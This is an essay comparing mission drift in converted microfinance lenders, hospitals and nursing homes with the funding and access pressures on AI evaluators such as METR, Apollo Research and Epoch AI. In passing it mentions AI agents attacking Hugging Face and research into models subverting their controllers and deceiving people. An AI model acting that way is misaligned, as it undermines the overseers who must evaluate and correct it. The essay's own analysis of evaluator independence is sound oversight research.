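Microfinance lenders make small loans to people ordinary banks turn away. Many began as charities. In 1992 a Bolivian charity called PRODEM became a bank, BancoSol, and according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, more than 200 other lenders have since made a similar change. The lenders mostly wanted more capital than donors would give and the right to take deposits, which most countries reserve for regulated institutions.

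A $200 loan can take as much staff time as a $2,000 loan, so a lender that wants more profit has a reason to look for richer borrowers. Mersland and Strøm (2010), in *Microfinance mission drift?*, turn this into an equation. Without its terms for deposits and risk, it is:

average loan = (profit per borrower + running cost per borrower) ÷ interest margin

The interest margin is the gap between the rate the lender charges and the rate at which it could borrow the money. If a lender with a 20% margin spends $60 per borrower on running costs and wants $20 of profit from each, its average loan has to be $400. If new shareholders want $40 of profit per borrower, the average has to rise to $500. But if they also cut running costs to $40 per borrower, the average can go back to $400. Becoming a company could therefore raise or lower the average loan, depending on whether the extra profit demanded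 is larger or smaller than the savings in running costs.

*From NGOs to banks* (D'Espallier, Goedecke and colleagues, 2016) examined 66 lenders that turned into shareholder-owned companies. It used each lender's earlier years to predict how that lender would have developed without the change, allowing for its size and age, national income and industry trends. It compared the prediction with what happened over the following seven years.

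Interest income as a share of loans, a rough measure of what borrowers pay, fell from 39.5% to 33.6%. The researchers attribute 3.9 percentage points of that drop to the change of form. They also attribute a 1.1-point cut in running costs, as a share of loans, to the change. The average loan rose from $566 to $1,368. This is only a before-and-after comparison, so some of the increase might have happened without the change, although loan sizes had grown only modestly until that year.

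Cheaper credit is a benefit, but the study can't show that the original borrowers received it. Large loans cost less to administer per dollar lent, so a lender that moved to richer customers could charge lower rates without serving poor ones any better. The study also had no control group. All but five of the 66 lenders were regulated, so rules on fees and interest rates may explain some of the changes the study attributes to the new legal form.

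Researchers disagree about what a larger average loan means. Suppose a lender keeps all of its 1,000 borrowers at $500 each and adds 500 shopkeepers who borrow $3,000 each. Its average loan rises from $500 to $1,333, though no poor borrower has lost anything. The average may also rise because existing customers' businesses are growing, or because those customers always wanted more than the charity could afford to lend. Roy Mersland, who worked on the study of 66 lenders, told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that the increase could mean lenders have drifted or are finally giving the same people loans that suit them. But Mersland also said that the new banks often have to turn away people who lack documents such as tax cards or marriage certificates, and those people are probably among the poorest.

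Frank's *Stemming the Tide of Mission Drift*, a study for Women's World Banking, takes a more direct approach by looking at who the borrowers are. Women's World Banking is a network of lenders that focuses on low-income women. Frank compared 27 lenders, most of which had become regulated companies, with about 25 similar lenders that had remained nonprofits, using data from 2002 to 2006. Women's share of the converted lenders' borrowers fell from 88% two years before the change to 60% four years after it. In the comparison group, their share rose slightly.

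The converted lenders also grew much faster, from an average of about 35,000 borrowers to 131,000, while the others grew from 40,000 to 82,000. A lender that grew as much as the average converted lender while its share of women borrowers fell from 88% to 60% would still go from serving about 31,000 women to about 79,000. So whether these lenders drifted depends on whether their mission was to serve women in particular or to reach as many women as possible. The sample was too small for Frank's statistical analysis to settle whether the conversion caused the change.

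Mersland and Strøm found no drift across the industry as a whole in rating agencies' data on 379 lenders in 74 countries from 1998 to 2008. The average loan was slightly smaller in 2007 than in 1999, even though average income in developing countries roughly doubled over about the same period. Lending to groups and in rural areas became more common. However, the lenders reported less focus on women.

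This is consistent with the other two studies, because the industry average can hold steady while converted lenders move towards richer customers and new charities start with the poorest. Mersland and Strøm mention that lenders with smaller loans might have joined their sample later. They also found that loans tended to be larger where profit per borrower was higher, as their equation predicts, and that costs mattered even more than profit. A wasteful charity can therefore neglect the poorest borrowers even though it has no shareholders.

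### Hospitals: two studies, two answers

Hospitals have an outcome that hardly anyone disputes, patient survival. Picone, Chou and Sloan (2002), in *Are for-profit hospital conversions harmful to patients and to Medicare?*, expected new owners to cut the parts of care that outsiders can't easily see. People notice a death during a hospital stay, but if a heart patient dies eight months later because nobody prescribed the right drugs at discharge, the family may never connect the death to the missing prescription.

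Picone and colleagues studied patients on Medicare, the US public insurance program for older people, and compared each converting hospital with itself at least five years earlier. One to two years after a hospital became for-profit, its patients' chance of dying within a year of admission was about 9 percentage points higher. From the third year on, the risk was back to its earlier level. Staff numbers fell most in the same two years, and the researchers suggest that managers cut too deeply, saw the results and relented.

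Patients didn't seem to have become sick enough to account for the rise in deaths. There was also no similar rise at hospitals that went from for-profit to nonprofit or government ownership, so the upheaval of getting a new owner probably doesn't fully explain it.

The estimate is imprecise, though, because only about 200 of the study's 73,503 admissions took place at converted hospitals in those two years. The true increase could plausibly have been anywhere from 2 to 17 points. The main analysis found no clear rise in deaths within 30 days or six months. A second version, which compared hospitals in the same area, showed a rise of 12 points, 5 of which remained after the third year.

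Karen Joynt, John Orav and Ashish Jha reached a different conclusion in a 2014 study in the medical journal JAMA, which The Incidental Economist's *What happens when hospitals flip to for-profit status?* describes. They matched converting hospitals with others of similar size and teaching status in the same market. The converting hospitals' finances improved, but their quality of care did not change. In Harvard Gazette's *Hospitals converting to for-profit status show better financial health* (2014), Jha calls a focus on profit status "a distraction" from improving care.

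| | Picone and colleagues | Joynt, Orav and Jha |
|---|---|---|
| Years | 1984–1995 | 2003–2010 |
| Hospitals that became for-profit | 133 | 237 |
| Patients at those hospitals | 2,592 admissions | About 1.8 million patients |
| Compared with | The same hospitals five or more years earlier, and hospitals that did not convert | The same hospitals up to two years earlier, and 631 matched hospitals |
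| Profit margin | Up 6 points after three or more years | Up 2.2 points, against 0.4 at the matched hospitals |
| Deaths | Up 9 points within a year of admission, for patients admitted one to two years after conversion | No meaningful change |

The later study is much larger, and its estimate of the gain in margins is fairly precise. Healio (2014) reports that margins rose 1.8 points more at the converted hospitals than at the matched hospitals, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.5 to 3.1. Timing can't explain why the two studies disagree about deaths. *Hospital for-profit conversion doesn't mean lower quality, study finds* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that the later study looked at the two years after conversion, when the earlier study found the most deaths.

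It is hard to tell from either study what would have happened without the conversions. Sloan (2002) points out in *Hospital Ownership Conversions* that many of the converted hospitals were in financial trouble and might have closed if nobody had bought them. Patients at a converted hospital with worse care could still be better off than with no hospital nearby. Sloan also analyzed a separate set of hospital records and found no change in deaths during the stay but more complications from pneumonia, which fits the suspicion that new owners protect the most visible results.

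### Did publishing quality scores make the difference?

Joynt, Orav and Jha suggested a reason the older results might no longer hold. Most of the earlier data came from the 1990s, before the US government's Hospital Compare program began to monitor hospital quality and before groups such as the Leapfrog Group, which campaigns for safer hospitals, had much influence. If outsiders can see when care gets worse, a new owner has less to gain from lowering its quality.

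This would be good news for AI safety, since it suggests that researchers could make commercial ownership safer by measuring and publishing quality. But the explanation was only a suggestion, and the two studies differ in their size, the patients they covered and how they measured care. Hospital buyers may also have become more competent between the 1980s and the 2000s.

Confirming this would require following conversions from both periods using the same measure, preferably deaths within a year of admission, where the older study found the clearest harm. If publication protects patients, the rise in deaths should disappear once publication starts, beginning with the hospitals that had to publish first. A second test would compare published and unpublished measures at the same hospitals. After a conversion, the published measures should not get worse, but at least some of the unpublished ones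 should.

*Corporate Behavior When Running the Firm for Stakeholders* (Herpfer, Lin and Maturana, 2024) provides some evidence on the second test, although that was not its aim. It studies 509 hospital conversions between 1991 and 2019. To separate the effect of converting from the effect of being in trouble, it uses laws in some states that require a hospital to get approval from the attorney general or a health agency before it converts. Hospitals in those states convert less often, for reasons that have little to do with their own condition.

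Conversion led hospitals to spend less on emergency rooms and to treat fewer patients on Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, which often pays hospitals less than the care costs. They added intensive care beds for surgery, which is profitable. One estimate of the cut in emergency spending is $55,000 per bed, more than the average hospital spent (about $40,000), so the direction of this result is easier to believe than its size. Herpfer and colleagues found no link between conversion and local death rates, which is consistent with the JAMA study.

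They also found that patients rated converted hospitals lower in a survey that the government requires and publishes. This result comes from a simpler comparison than their others, but it counts against the idea that publishing a measure is enough to keep it from declining. The JAMA study had no reliable measure of charity care, so it could have missed cuts to a service that loses money.

Published scores can also improve without the care improving. *Change of Ownership and Quality of Home Health Agency Care* covers 429 American agencies that send nurses and therapists to patients' homes and that changed owners between 2016 and 2019. Sixty of them became for-profit. Three years after a sale, the agencies' public ratings had risen by almost half a star. The agencies themselves reported several of the measures that improved, such as whether patients had become better at bathing. The number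 of patients hospitalized, which comes from insurance claims, did not change. The care may have improved in ways that don't prevent hospital stays, or the new owners may have reported results more generously.

### Nursing homes and impatient owners

Nursing homes were one of Hansmann's examples of contract failure, and many residents are too ill to move out if the care is bad. *Observational Evidence of For-Profit Delivery and Inferior Nursing Home Care* cites studies from the US and Sweden in which homes that became for-profit later declined on some measures of quality. It warns that the homes that convert may differ from the rest in ways researchers can't see. Homes that changed from for-profit to nonprofit generally improved, but the improvement began before the change, so the change can't have caused all of it.

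The strongest study, *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021), examines 1,674 American nursing homes that private equity firms bought between 2000 and 2017. Such firms buy businesses with investors' money and a lot of debt, usually hoping for a high return within a few years. All of the homes were already for-profit, so the study shows what happens when the pressure for profit increases, not when a nonprofit changes its legal form.

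In a simple comparison, deaths during a stay or in the following 90 days rose by about 2% after a purchase. But the homes had also started to admit healthier patients, which made them look safer than they were. To correct for this, Gupta and colleagues used the fact that people tend to choose a home close to where they live. Two similar patients may end up in different homes only because of their addresses, and comparing patients like these gave an increase of 11%. (This means 11% of the usual death rate, not 11 percentage points.)

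Hours of care from nursing assistants, who do most of the daily work, fell by 3%. But the homes employed more registered nurses, and care for the sickest patients seems not to have worsened. Lower-risk patients, whose care depends more on the assistants, suffered most of the harm.

Nursing homes have public star ratings too, which fell after the purchases. Gupta and colleagues cite earlier research in which such ratings had little or no effect on which homes people chose. Publishing ratings puts no pressure on owners if nobody acts on them, and some residents have nobody to act for them. *Do public nursing home care providers deliver higher quality than private providers?* mentions evidence that for-profit homes tend to give worse care to people who have dementia or no living relatives.

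### Drift without a conversion

Nonprofits can drift without changing their form. Judged by growth in loan size alone, the lenders in Frank's data that stayed nonprofit drifted faster than those that converted. Their average loan grew from $303 to $557, compared with $867 to $975 at the converted lenders. Some of the converted lenders had changed form in the 1990s, however, so their largest increases may have come before the data started.

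Competition is one cause of mission drift. Herpfer and colleagues cite the economist Mark Duggan's study of California, in which private nonprofit hospitals responded to a profitable opportunity much as for-profit ones did. Sloan describes other research suggesting that nonprofit hospitals copy the profit-seeking of their for-profit competitors. Such copying makes a finding of "no difference" harder to interpret. The JAMA study took its comparison hospitals from the same markets as the converted ones, so if the comparison hospitals had copied the new owners' methods, care could have gotten worse at both and the study would have found no difference.

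Donors can also pull a nonprofit away from its purpose, and they too may prefer results they can count. Suppose a charity exists to find out whether AI systems could hide their goals, and its largest donor comes to prefer policy briefs. The charity moves three of its eight researchers to briefs, which come out every month and are easy to list in a report. It has paid no profit to anyone, its tax return looks fine, and its board may not object. Lewellen, Phillips and Sertsios (2026), in *Control Without Ownership*, consider nonprofit governance relatively weak because what happens to the people in charge depends less on whether the organization meets its goals than it does in a company.

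The donor might be right that the briefs now matter more, so this kind of shift is not always drift. It would help to know whether the researchers would have made the same move with unconditional funding. Lenders also became companies partly to gain independence from donors, so a conversion might reduce drift caused by donors while causing another kind.

### What carries over to AI safety research

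The two hospital studies have conflicting findings, but both could measure what they were studying. AI safety research has no such measure. An economist in 2036 who wanted to study thirty safety organizations that had become companies would have no records of the harm each had prevented. The economist would have to use a proxy such as the number of papers on deception, which is ambiguous in the same way as loan size. A drop might mean that an organization had lost interest in the subject, or that it had solved the problem and moved on.

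A lack of evidence of drift in AI safety will mean very little. Critics of lenders could point to the missing women borrowers, and critics of hospitals could count deaths. But an evaluator that quietly stopped rereading transcripts by hand might show no sign of it for years, and its reports could even come out faster and be easier to read.

Drift at an evaluation company would probably happen in a similar way. New hospital owners seem to have saved money where families wouldn't notice, and an evaluation company under pressure would be tempted to do the same. The studies also suggest when to look for drift. At converted hospitals, the clearest harm came in the first two years. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, lenders usually began to change their business three to five years before the legal conversion and continued for at least five years afterward. Comparing Apollo's work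 just before and just after its conversion could therefore miss any changes it made in preparation or has yet to make.

Changes to the board may be visible before changes in the work. In a smaller sample of hospitals, Herpfer and colleagues found that conversion made a board 27 percentage points more likely to include someone with a business or law degree and 38 points less likely to include a doctor. The equivalent at a safety organization would be a board that no longer has anyone who can follow the experiments.

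Specific obligations also seem to have worked better than general ones. The services that hospitals cut after converting were largely those the tax authority expects of nonprofit hospitals, such as an emergency room open to everyone. Herpfer and colleagues conclude that the tax code had served part of the board's function. A safety company's charter or a grant agreement could similarly require, say, that researchers spend a fifth of their time on questions no customer has asked about. Compliance would be fairly easy to check, though the quality of the research would not be.

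Other parts of the record apply less well to AI evaluators. Many hospitals converted because they were failing, and chains often took them over and brought in their own managers. Apollo converted while demand for its work was growing, and its founders stayed in charge, which should make sudden cuts less likely. On the other hand, most lenders that became companies also came under a banking regulator, while an evaluator that converts gets investors but no new regulator.

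The best news from microfinance is that loans became cheaper, but this is less encouraging for evaluators. The lenders were supposed to help borrowers, so at least some of the savings reached the right people. If an evaluation company becomes more efficient, the AI companies that buy its tests pay less. The public benefits only if the tests are still good enough to catch a dangerous model, or if the company spends some of the savings on improving them.

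## Who pays, who grants access, and what dependence does to findings

An evaluator without customers avoids pressure from them, but it still needs money for salaries and computing, and it needs AI companies to give it access to unreleased models. Whoever provides the money or access can withdraw it, and researchers who know that may soften a finding without anyone asking them to.

### Three policies on money

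METR gets its funding from donations and a small contract to advise the European AI Office. It doesn't accept money from AI companies, or gifts that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct. Its policy on employee gifts used to be less strict. In an undated fundraising post, METR said it was open to gifts from individual employees, within limits such as excluding senior decision-makers and keeping these gifts below half of its funding.

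The stricter rule shrinks the pool of potential donors, because many of the people who worry about AI and have money to give work at these companies. METR also competes with the companies for staff, and it wrote in the same post that the companies' rapidly rising pay made hiring harder. It does accept a significant quantity of free tokens, which are in effect credits for using the companies' models, and it listed free model access as a conflicting incentive.

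Apollo Research thinks evaluators should charge for their work, as they do in established industries. It asks for a market-rate fee that doesn't depend on the result, and it turns down grants and investments from organizations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Anyone with a financial interest in one of these organizations stays out of its evaluation. Apollo published these rules in November 2025, before it had a product, and they don't mention software sales. A company that Apollo evaluates could therefore also become a large customer for its monitoring tool.

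Epoch AI combines the two approaches. Most of its money comes from grants and donations, but it also lists paid or collaborative work with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. When it considers a partner, it asks whether it would keep full editorial independence over anything it can publish. It has also committed to disclosing research sponsorship and agreements that give companies access to data.

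Epoch also invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, so it will have more to spend if AI becomes very important. The holdings are part of a diversified portfolio and probably don't affect its research much, but they give it a small stake in the industry it makes forecasts about.

| | METR | Apollo Research | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main income | Donations | Customers and investors, with some philanthropy | Grants and donations |
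| From AI companies | Free tokens and model access, but no money | Market-rate fees, model access | Fees for some projects |
| Main safeguard | No gifts from frontier companies' employees | Fees never depend on results | Editorial independence and disclosure |
| What it could still lose | Access | Access and repeat business | Its largest donor, company clients |

Apollo's ban on result-based fees removes the most direct incentive, but an evaluator also has to consider whether the client will hire it again. Suppose it charges $500,000 per assessment regardless of its findings, and the client returns 90% of the time if its reports are comfortable for the client and 70% of the time if they are candid. An evaluator that writes comfortable reports can expect ten assessments in total (1 ÷ 0.1), worth $5 million, while one that writes candid reports can expect 3.3 (1 ÷ 0.3), worth about $1.7 million.

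Refusing money removes only part of the pressure. If the fee is zero, neither evaluator earns anything, but the comfortable one still gets to examine ten models and the candid one only three, which is a serious loss for an organization whose purpose is to examine models.

### FrontierMath

Epoch learned how much disclosure matters from FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult math problems that it released in November 2024. Dozens of mathematicians wrote problems for it. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25% of the problems, while no earlier model had solved more than about 2%. Epoch updated its paper the same day to acknowledge OpenAI's support.

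In January 2025, a contractor for Epoch wrote on the forum LessWrong that many of the mathematicians who contributed to the benchmark had not known about OpenAI's involvement. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and could see most of the problems and solutions. This mattered because a benchmark is only useful if people believe the companies being tested haven't studied the answers. Some contributors might also have refused to help if they had known who would own their work.

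Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied that Epoch had made a mistake. Its contract had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around the time of the o3 announcement, and Besiroglu said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Epoch later said that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and that Epoch would withhold the solutions to 50 of them as a check.

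This check can catch only flagrant cheating. If a model can really solve 25% of the problems, its score on a random 50 will usually fall between 13% and 37%. The check would easily detect that a company had memorized the other 250 problems, but not that it had gained a few percentage points from seeing them.

There is no good evidence that OpenAI cheated. The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025, but that version differed from the announced one, and Epoch used a newer set of problems. By publishing the score, Epoch showed that it would report a result its sponsor was unlikely to welcome. The secrecy caused the damage, because outsiders had to wonder about a conflict of interest that contributors could have considered before they wrote any problems.

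Epoch still works with OpenAI, including on an audit of FrontierMath's data in 2026, but it now lists the projects publicly. Philanthropic funders have also contributed to the benchmark. Coefficient Giving paid $70,000 for improvements, and Schmidt Sciences supported a pilot version made up of unsolved problems.

### What METR gained and gave up

METR's Frontier Risk Report is a good test of dependence without payment, because METR relied on four AI companies for access to their internal models. Its most important gain was the right to publish the industry-wide report without the companies' approval. Under some earlier agreements, METR had to submit evaluation reports for review and approval. OpenAI has described a similar practice, in which it checks outside assessors' detailed work for confidentiality and accuracy before they publish it. An accuracy check is useful, but a company that must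 approve the final text can also delay it or argue over every sentence.

In return, METR accepted terms that made the report harder to interpret:

- A company could leave silently partway through.
- Companies could remove or anonymize non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged it highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions.
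- METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety.

METR also left out some unflattering claims, and it acknowledged that its need for good relationships with the companies had affected both the terms and its later decisions.

The right to leave silently is a problem because it affects which companies readers hear about. If six companies had joined and the two with the worst problems had left, the published report would have looked the same as if only four had ever joined. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the terms would have kept readers from finding out.

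Avoiding comparisons also weakens the incentive to improve. A company that does badly would worry much more about a report that ranked it last than about one that described the industry as a whole. But companies might not have participated if they knew they would be ranked, which would have left METR with little non-public information to assess.

METR stands by its conclusions and considers the pilot an excellent step forward. That seems fair, because the report published information that companies had previously kept private, and METR was frank about the terms, so readers can discount the findings appropriately. A commenter on METR's summary was more pessimistic, writing that an evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

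The imbalance isn't total, though. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a later METR report on how much Anthropic was speeding up its model development with AI caused concern in the field, and some people called for new regulation. METR needed access to write that report, and its decision to publish shows that dependence had not completely silenced it.

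### Working inside OpenAI

In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, frontier AI companies promised outsiders much deeper access. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a commitment to "employee-like access" to training, evaluation and deployment. Apollo welcomed the promise but warned that it might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies ignored their findings.

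OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 16, names four embedded assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and the nonprofit research lab Transluce. According to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), its six evaluators will study whether training encourages models to subvert the people who control them, and whether anyone would notice if they did. Apollo plans to publish two reports and has the right to explain what its findings can and can't establish.

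In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the main restrictions on what Apollo can publish. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish something it learned from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

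Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of a six-week project on OpenAI's own alignment tests. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. OpenAI approves which Transluce employees take part and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. It also decides on requests for more access. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which is a significant gap because some of the most serious risks may arise before a model is released.

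Two other terms compensate for some of this. Transluce will publish what access it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how that affected its conclusions. The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee will get the unredacted report, including the results that the public can't see.

Transluce acknowledges that these arrangements give assessors less access than an employee has. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This would probably discourage someone who wanted to report a problem quietly. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that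 no standards for this kind of assessment exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

The first public dispute came less than three weeks after the announcement. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterization. According to *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026), Nightingale researchers thought the limits could leave Apollo unable to reach a definitive finding.

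The dispute is evidence both for and against the idea that dependence silences evaluators. Apollo publicly criticized a company it relies on while its project was still under way. But OpenAI apparently had the power to narrow the project after Apollo announced it, and Apollo's main recourse was to complain. A small evaluator can't complain publicly very often if it wants to keep working with the same few companies.

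Goodfire's assignment looks less like an assessment. It will use interpretability tools to monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire also plans to publish findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined because it thought it could do more good on its own.

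If the report is right, Goodfire stood by its commitment when doing so was unusually expensive. The offer also points to a conflict of interest that rules about fees don't cover. The owners of an evaluation company may hope to sell it to one of the companies it evaluates, and a harsh report could hurt their chances. METR and Transluce are nonprofits, so they have no shares for an AI company to buy.

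### When one donor gives almost everything

Evaluators funded by donations can depend on one donor just as heavily. Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, has given Epoch AI $47,845,707. That is 96% of the $50,056,707 in donations that Epoch lists with a stated amount. The next largest donor on the list, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, gave $646,000, or a little over 1%.

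Epoch lists only donations of $70,000 or more and gives no figure for Schmidt Sciences. These omissions probably don't change Coefficient's share of donations much. That share would fall to 80% only if other donors had given another $9.75 million, which is at least 140 gifts of just under $70,000. The calculation also leaves out what clients pay Epoch, so Coefficient's share of total income is lower than 96%, by an unknown amount.

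A donor this large can influence research without giving orders. Epoch's staff presumably have a good idea of which questions interest Coefficient, and a proposal that fits those interests is safer. If Coefficient thinks AI will advance quickly, for example, an Epoch researcher might check evidence of a slowdown three times before publishing it, but check evidence of rapid progress only once. Both results could be correct, but the public would hear about the rapid progress sooner. Nothing suggests that Epoch works this way, but it would be hard for an outsider to tell.

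Open Philanthropy also funds many of the people who might notice problems in work it supports, so researchers at several organizations may share a reason not to challenge the assumptions it favors. It gave Apollo more than $2 million when Apollo was a nonprofit, and Good Ventures, the foundation behind much of its grantmaking, funded Berkeley's CHAI. Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Good Ventures, was also an early investor in Anthropic, so the field can't always separate philanthropic money from the AI industry.

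On the other hand, a dominant donor can make some things possible that many small donors could not. Coefficient's October 2026 award of $22.7 million, which Epoch lists as general support, is almost half of the total funding on Epoch's list. With that much money, an organization can collect data for years before the results are useful, give them away, and turn down a client who wants control over what it publishes.

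One large donor also has more reason to check the work than many small donors do. If a hundred donors each provide 1% of the budget, each can leave the checking to the others. A donor who pays for nearly everything would lose much more if the research were bad, and can afford to hire someone who understands it. How well the donor checks the work depends on how grantmakers judge research.

METR has a longer list of supporters, including the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and the UK's AI Security Institute. This probably makes it harder for any one of them to influence its work. But the list doesn't include amounts, so METR's funding could be similarly concentrated. Some supporters are pooled funds, which may draw on the same few rich people.

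Donors can give up some of their power without losing the advantages of size. A four-year grant gives researchers about three years without having to worry about renewal. A donor could also promise a year of reduced funding before it leaves, so that an organization that publishes something unwelcome has time to look for money elsewhere. The donor would then find it harder to stop funding work that turns out to be poor.

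### What happened when factories stopped choosing their auditors

The best evidence on how payment affects findings comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants with a high potential to pollute had to get an annual environmental audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test an alternative over two years. They randomly selected 233 of 473 plants for a new system:

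- Each plant got an auditor at random and could not pick its own.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, which was high enough to cover a proper audit.
- Independent engineers returned to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports were accurate.

The other 240 plants continued to choose and pay their auditors, who reported that only 7% of the plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke. When engineers repeated the measurements, they found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' false readings were just below the limit.

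Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The plants responded by reducing pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations overall, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants. The improvement in reporting held up when the researchers compared the same audit firms' work under both systems, so the auditors' character doesn't explain it.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much random assignment, the repeat measurements and the better pay each contributed to the improvement. The pool might have achieved little if nobody had checked the readings.

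Gujarat's auditors were also much more corrupt than AI evaluators seem to be. Some were more or less selling certificates, whereas METR and Apollo employ researchers who care about the subject and have scientific reputations to protect. A similar reform in AI would probably improve honesty less. But AI companies have the same kind of power as the plants, since both can decide whether an inspector is invited back.

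### How drug companies get favorable trials without faking them

Clinical trials are a closer match for well-meaning evaluators. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, combined studies that compared drug and medical device trials by who funded them. Company-funded trials were 27% more likely to report that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion. If 50 of 100 independently funded trials found that a drug worked, about 64 of 100 company-funded trials would.

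Sloppy methods don't seem to be the reason. The company-funded trials did about as well as the others on standard measures of quality, and better on blinding, which keeps people from knowing who got which treatment. But their conclusions matched their results less often.

Company-funded trials might favor the sponsor's drug without any bias if companies are good at choosing drugs that work. Heres and colleagues (2006) avoided this problem by looking at trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with each other. The sponsor's drug came out ahead in 90% of the company-funded trials. Depending on who paid, olanzapine beat risperidone, risperidone beat quetiapine, and quetiapine beat olanzapine, which can't all be true. Sponsors could get these results without falsifying anything, by choosing the doses, the patients and the way of measuring success.

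An AI company has similar choices when it commissions a test. It can decide which version of a model the evaluator sees, for how long, and which risks to cover. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) also lists less obvious obstacles. Companies sometimes set very low limits on how many queries an evaluator can run, change the model halfway through a test, or replace it with a weaker version when their servers are busy. These practices make a test less likely to find problems, even when the company doesn't intend that.

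Drug trials also show the effect silent exit can have. Turner and colleagues (2008) compared published antidepressant trials with the records companies had to send to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA considered 38 of the 74 trials positive, and all but one of these were published in journals. Of the other 36, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that made them look positive, and only three were published as negative. A doctor who read every published trial would have thought 94% of them had succeeded, but the FDA considered only 51% of all 74 trials positive.

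Turner and colleagues could calculate the real figure only because a regulator had a list of every trial, including the unpublished ones. AI testing has no such complete public list. A simple remedy would be a public register where evaluators record each assessment before it begins, so that readers can see which ones never led to a report. The register wouldn't need to reveal any findings, but companies would have to give up the right to withdraw from an assessment without public notice.

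### Remedies that evaluators have proposed

Brundage and colleagues propose rules for "frontier AI auditing", in which outside experts would use non-public information to check whether companies' safety and security claims are true. They want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, companies to accept standard terms so that they can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and people to observe a cooling-off period when moving between auditors and companies. They also propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

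Each audit would carry one of four assurance levels to show how much it depended on the company. Readers could then tell a three-day test from a deep investigation without studying the contract. At the first level, which is the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them. The second requires more non-public information and less trust in the company's statements. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but the two highest levels aren't yet feasible.

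The authors include people from METR, Apollo, Transluce and Epoch, and auditors would benefit from a rule requiring everyone to be audited. But these people also know how the current system works, and the proposals would restrict auditors as well as AI companies.

The AI Evaluator Forum, which METR, Transluce and six other organizations founded in December 2025, has taken a smaller step by publishing AEF-1, a standard for the minimum conditions under which third-party evaluators should operate. Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot.

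A shared minimum should help evaluators most in negotiations. An evaluator that rejects a bad contract alone may lose the job to a competitor, but if every credible evaluator rejects the same terms, the company has to improve them or go without a credible evaluator. This works only as long as the evaluators all keep refusing, and the forum can't force a company to accept any terms. Apollo was not one of the forum's founders.

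Brundage and colleagues also warn that auditors who compete for contracts from the companies they audit may end up rubber-stamping. They mention insurers, regulators, business customers and an industry-wide levy as other possible sources of funding, but don't recommend any of these yet because there is too little evidence.

Insurers look promising because they lose money if they underestimate a risk, but their losses are capped at the policy limit. If a policy covers up to $500 million of damage, the insurer would pay the same for a $500 billion disaster as for a $500 million one, so it has no financial reason to look harder for the larger one.

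### Would a common pool work for AI?

A common pool would apply the Gujarat system to AI. Companies would pay into it, and an independent administrator would assign evaluators at random and pay them a fixed fee. A levy of 0.1% on $20 billion of revenue would raise $20 million a year, not much less than Coefficient's latest award to Epoch. In the earlier example, the candid evaluator would get as much work as the comfortable one, because the client would no longer decide whom to rehire.

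| What Gujarat's plants faced | AI testing in 2026 |
|---|---|
| They had to have an audit | Often voluntary; companies that signed the EU's code of practice must have outside evaluations if they can find qualified assessors |
| They could not choose the auditor | Companies choose, and may approve individual staff |
| The auditor's pay came from a pool | Pay comes from donors or the company, and some evaluators work unpaid |
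| Engineers repeated some measurements | Nobody routinely repeats tests that need non-public access |
| Engineers could measure the true pollution | Nobody knows how often a model would really deceive people |

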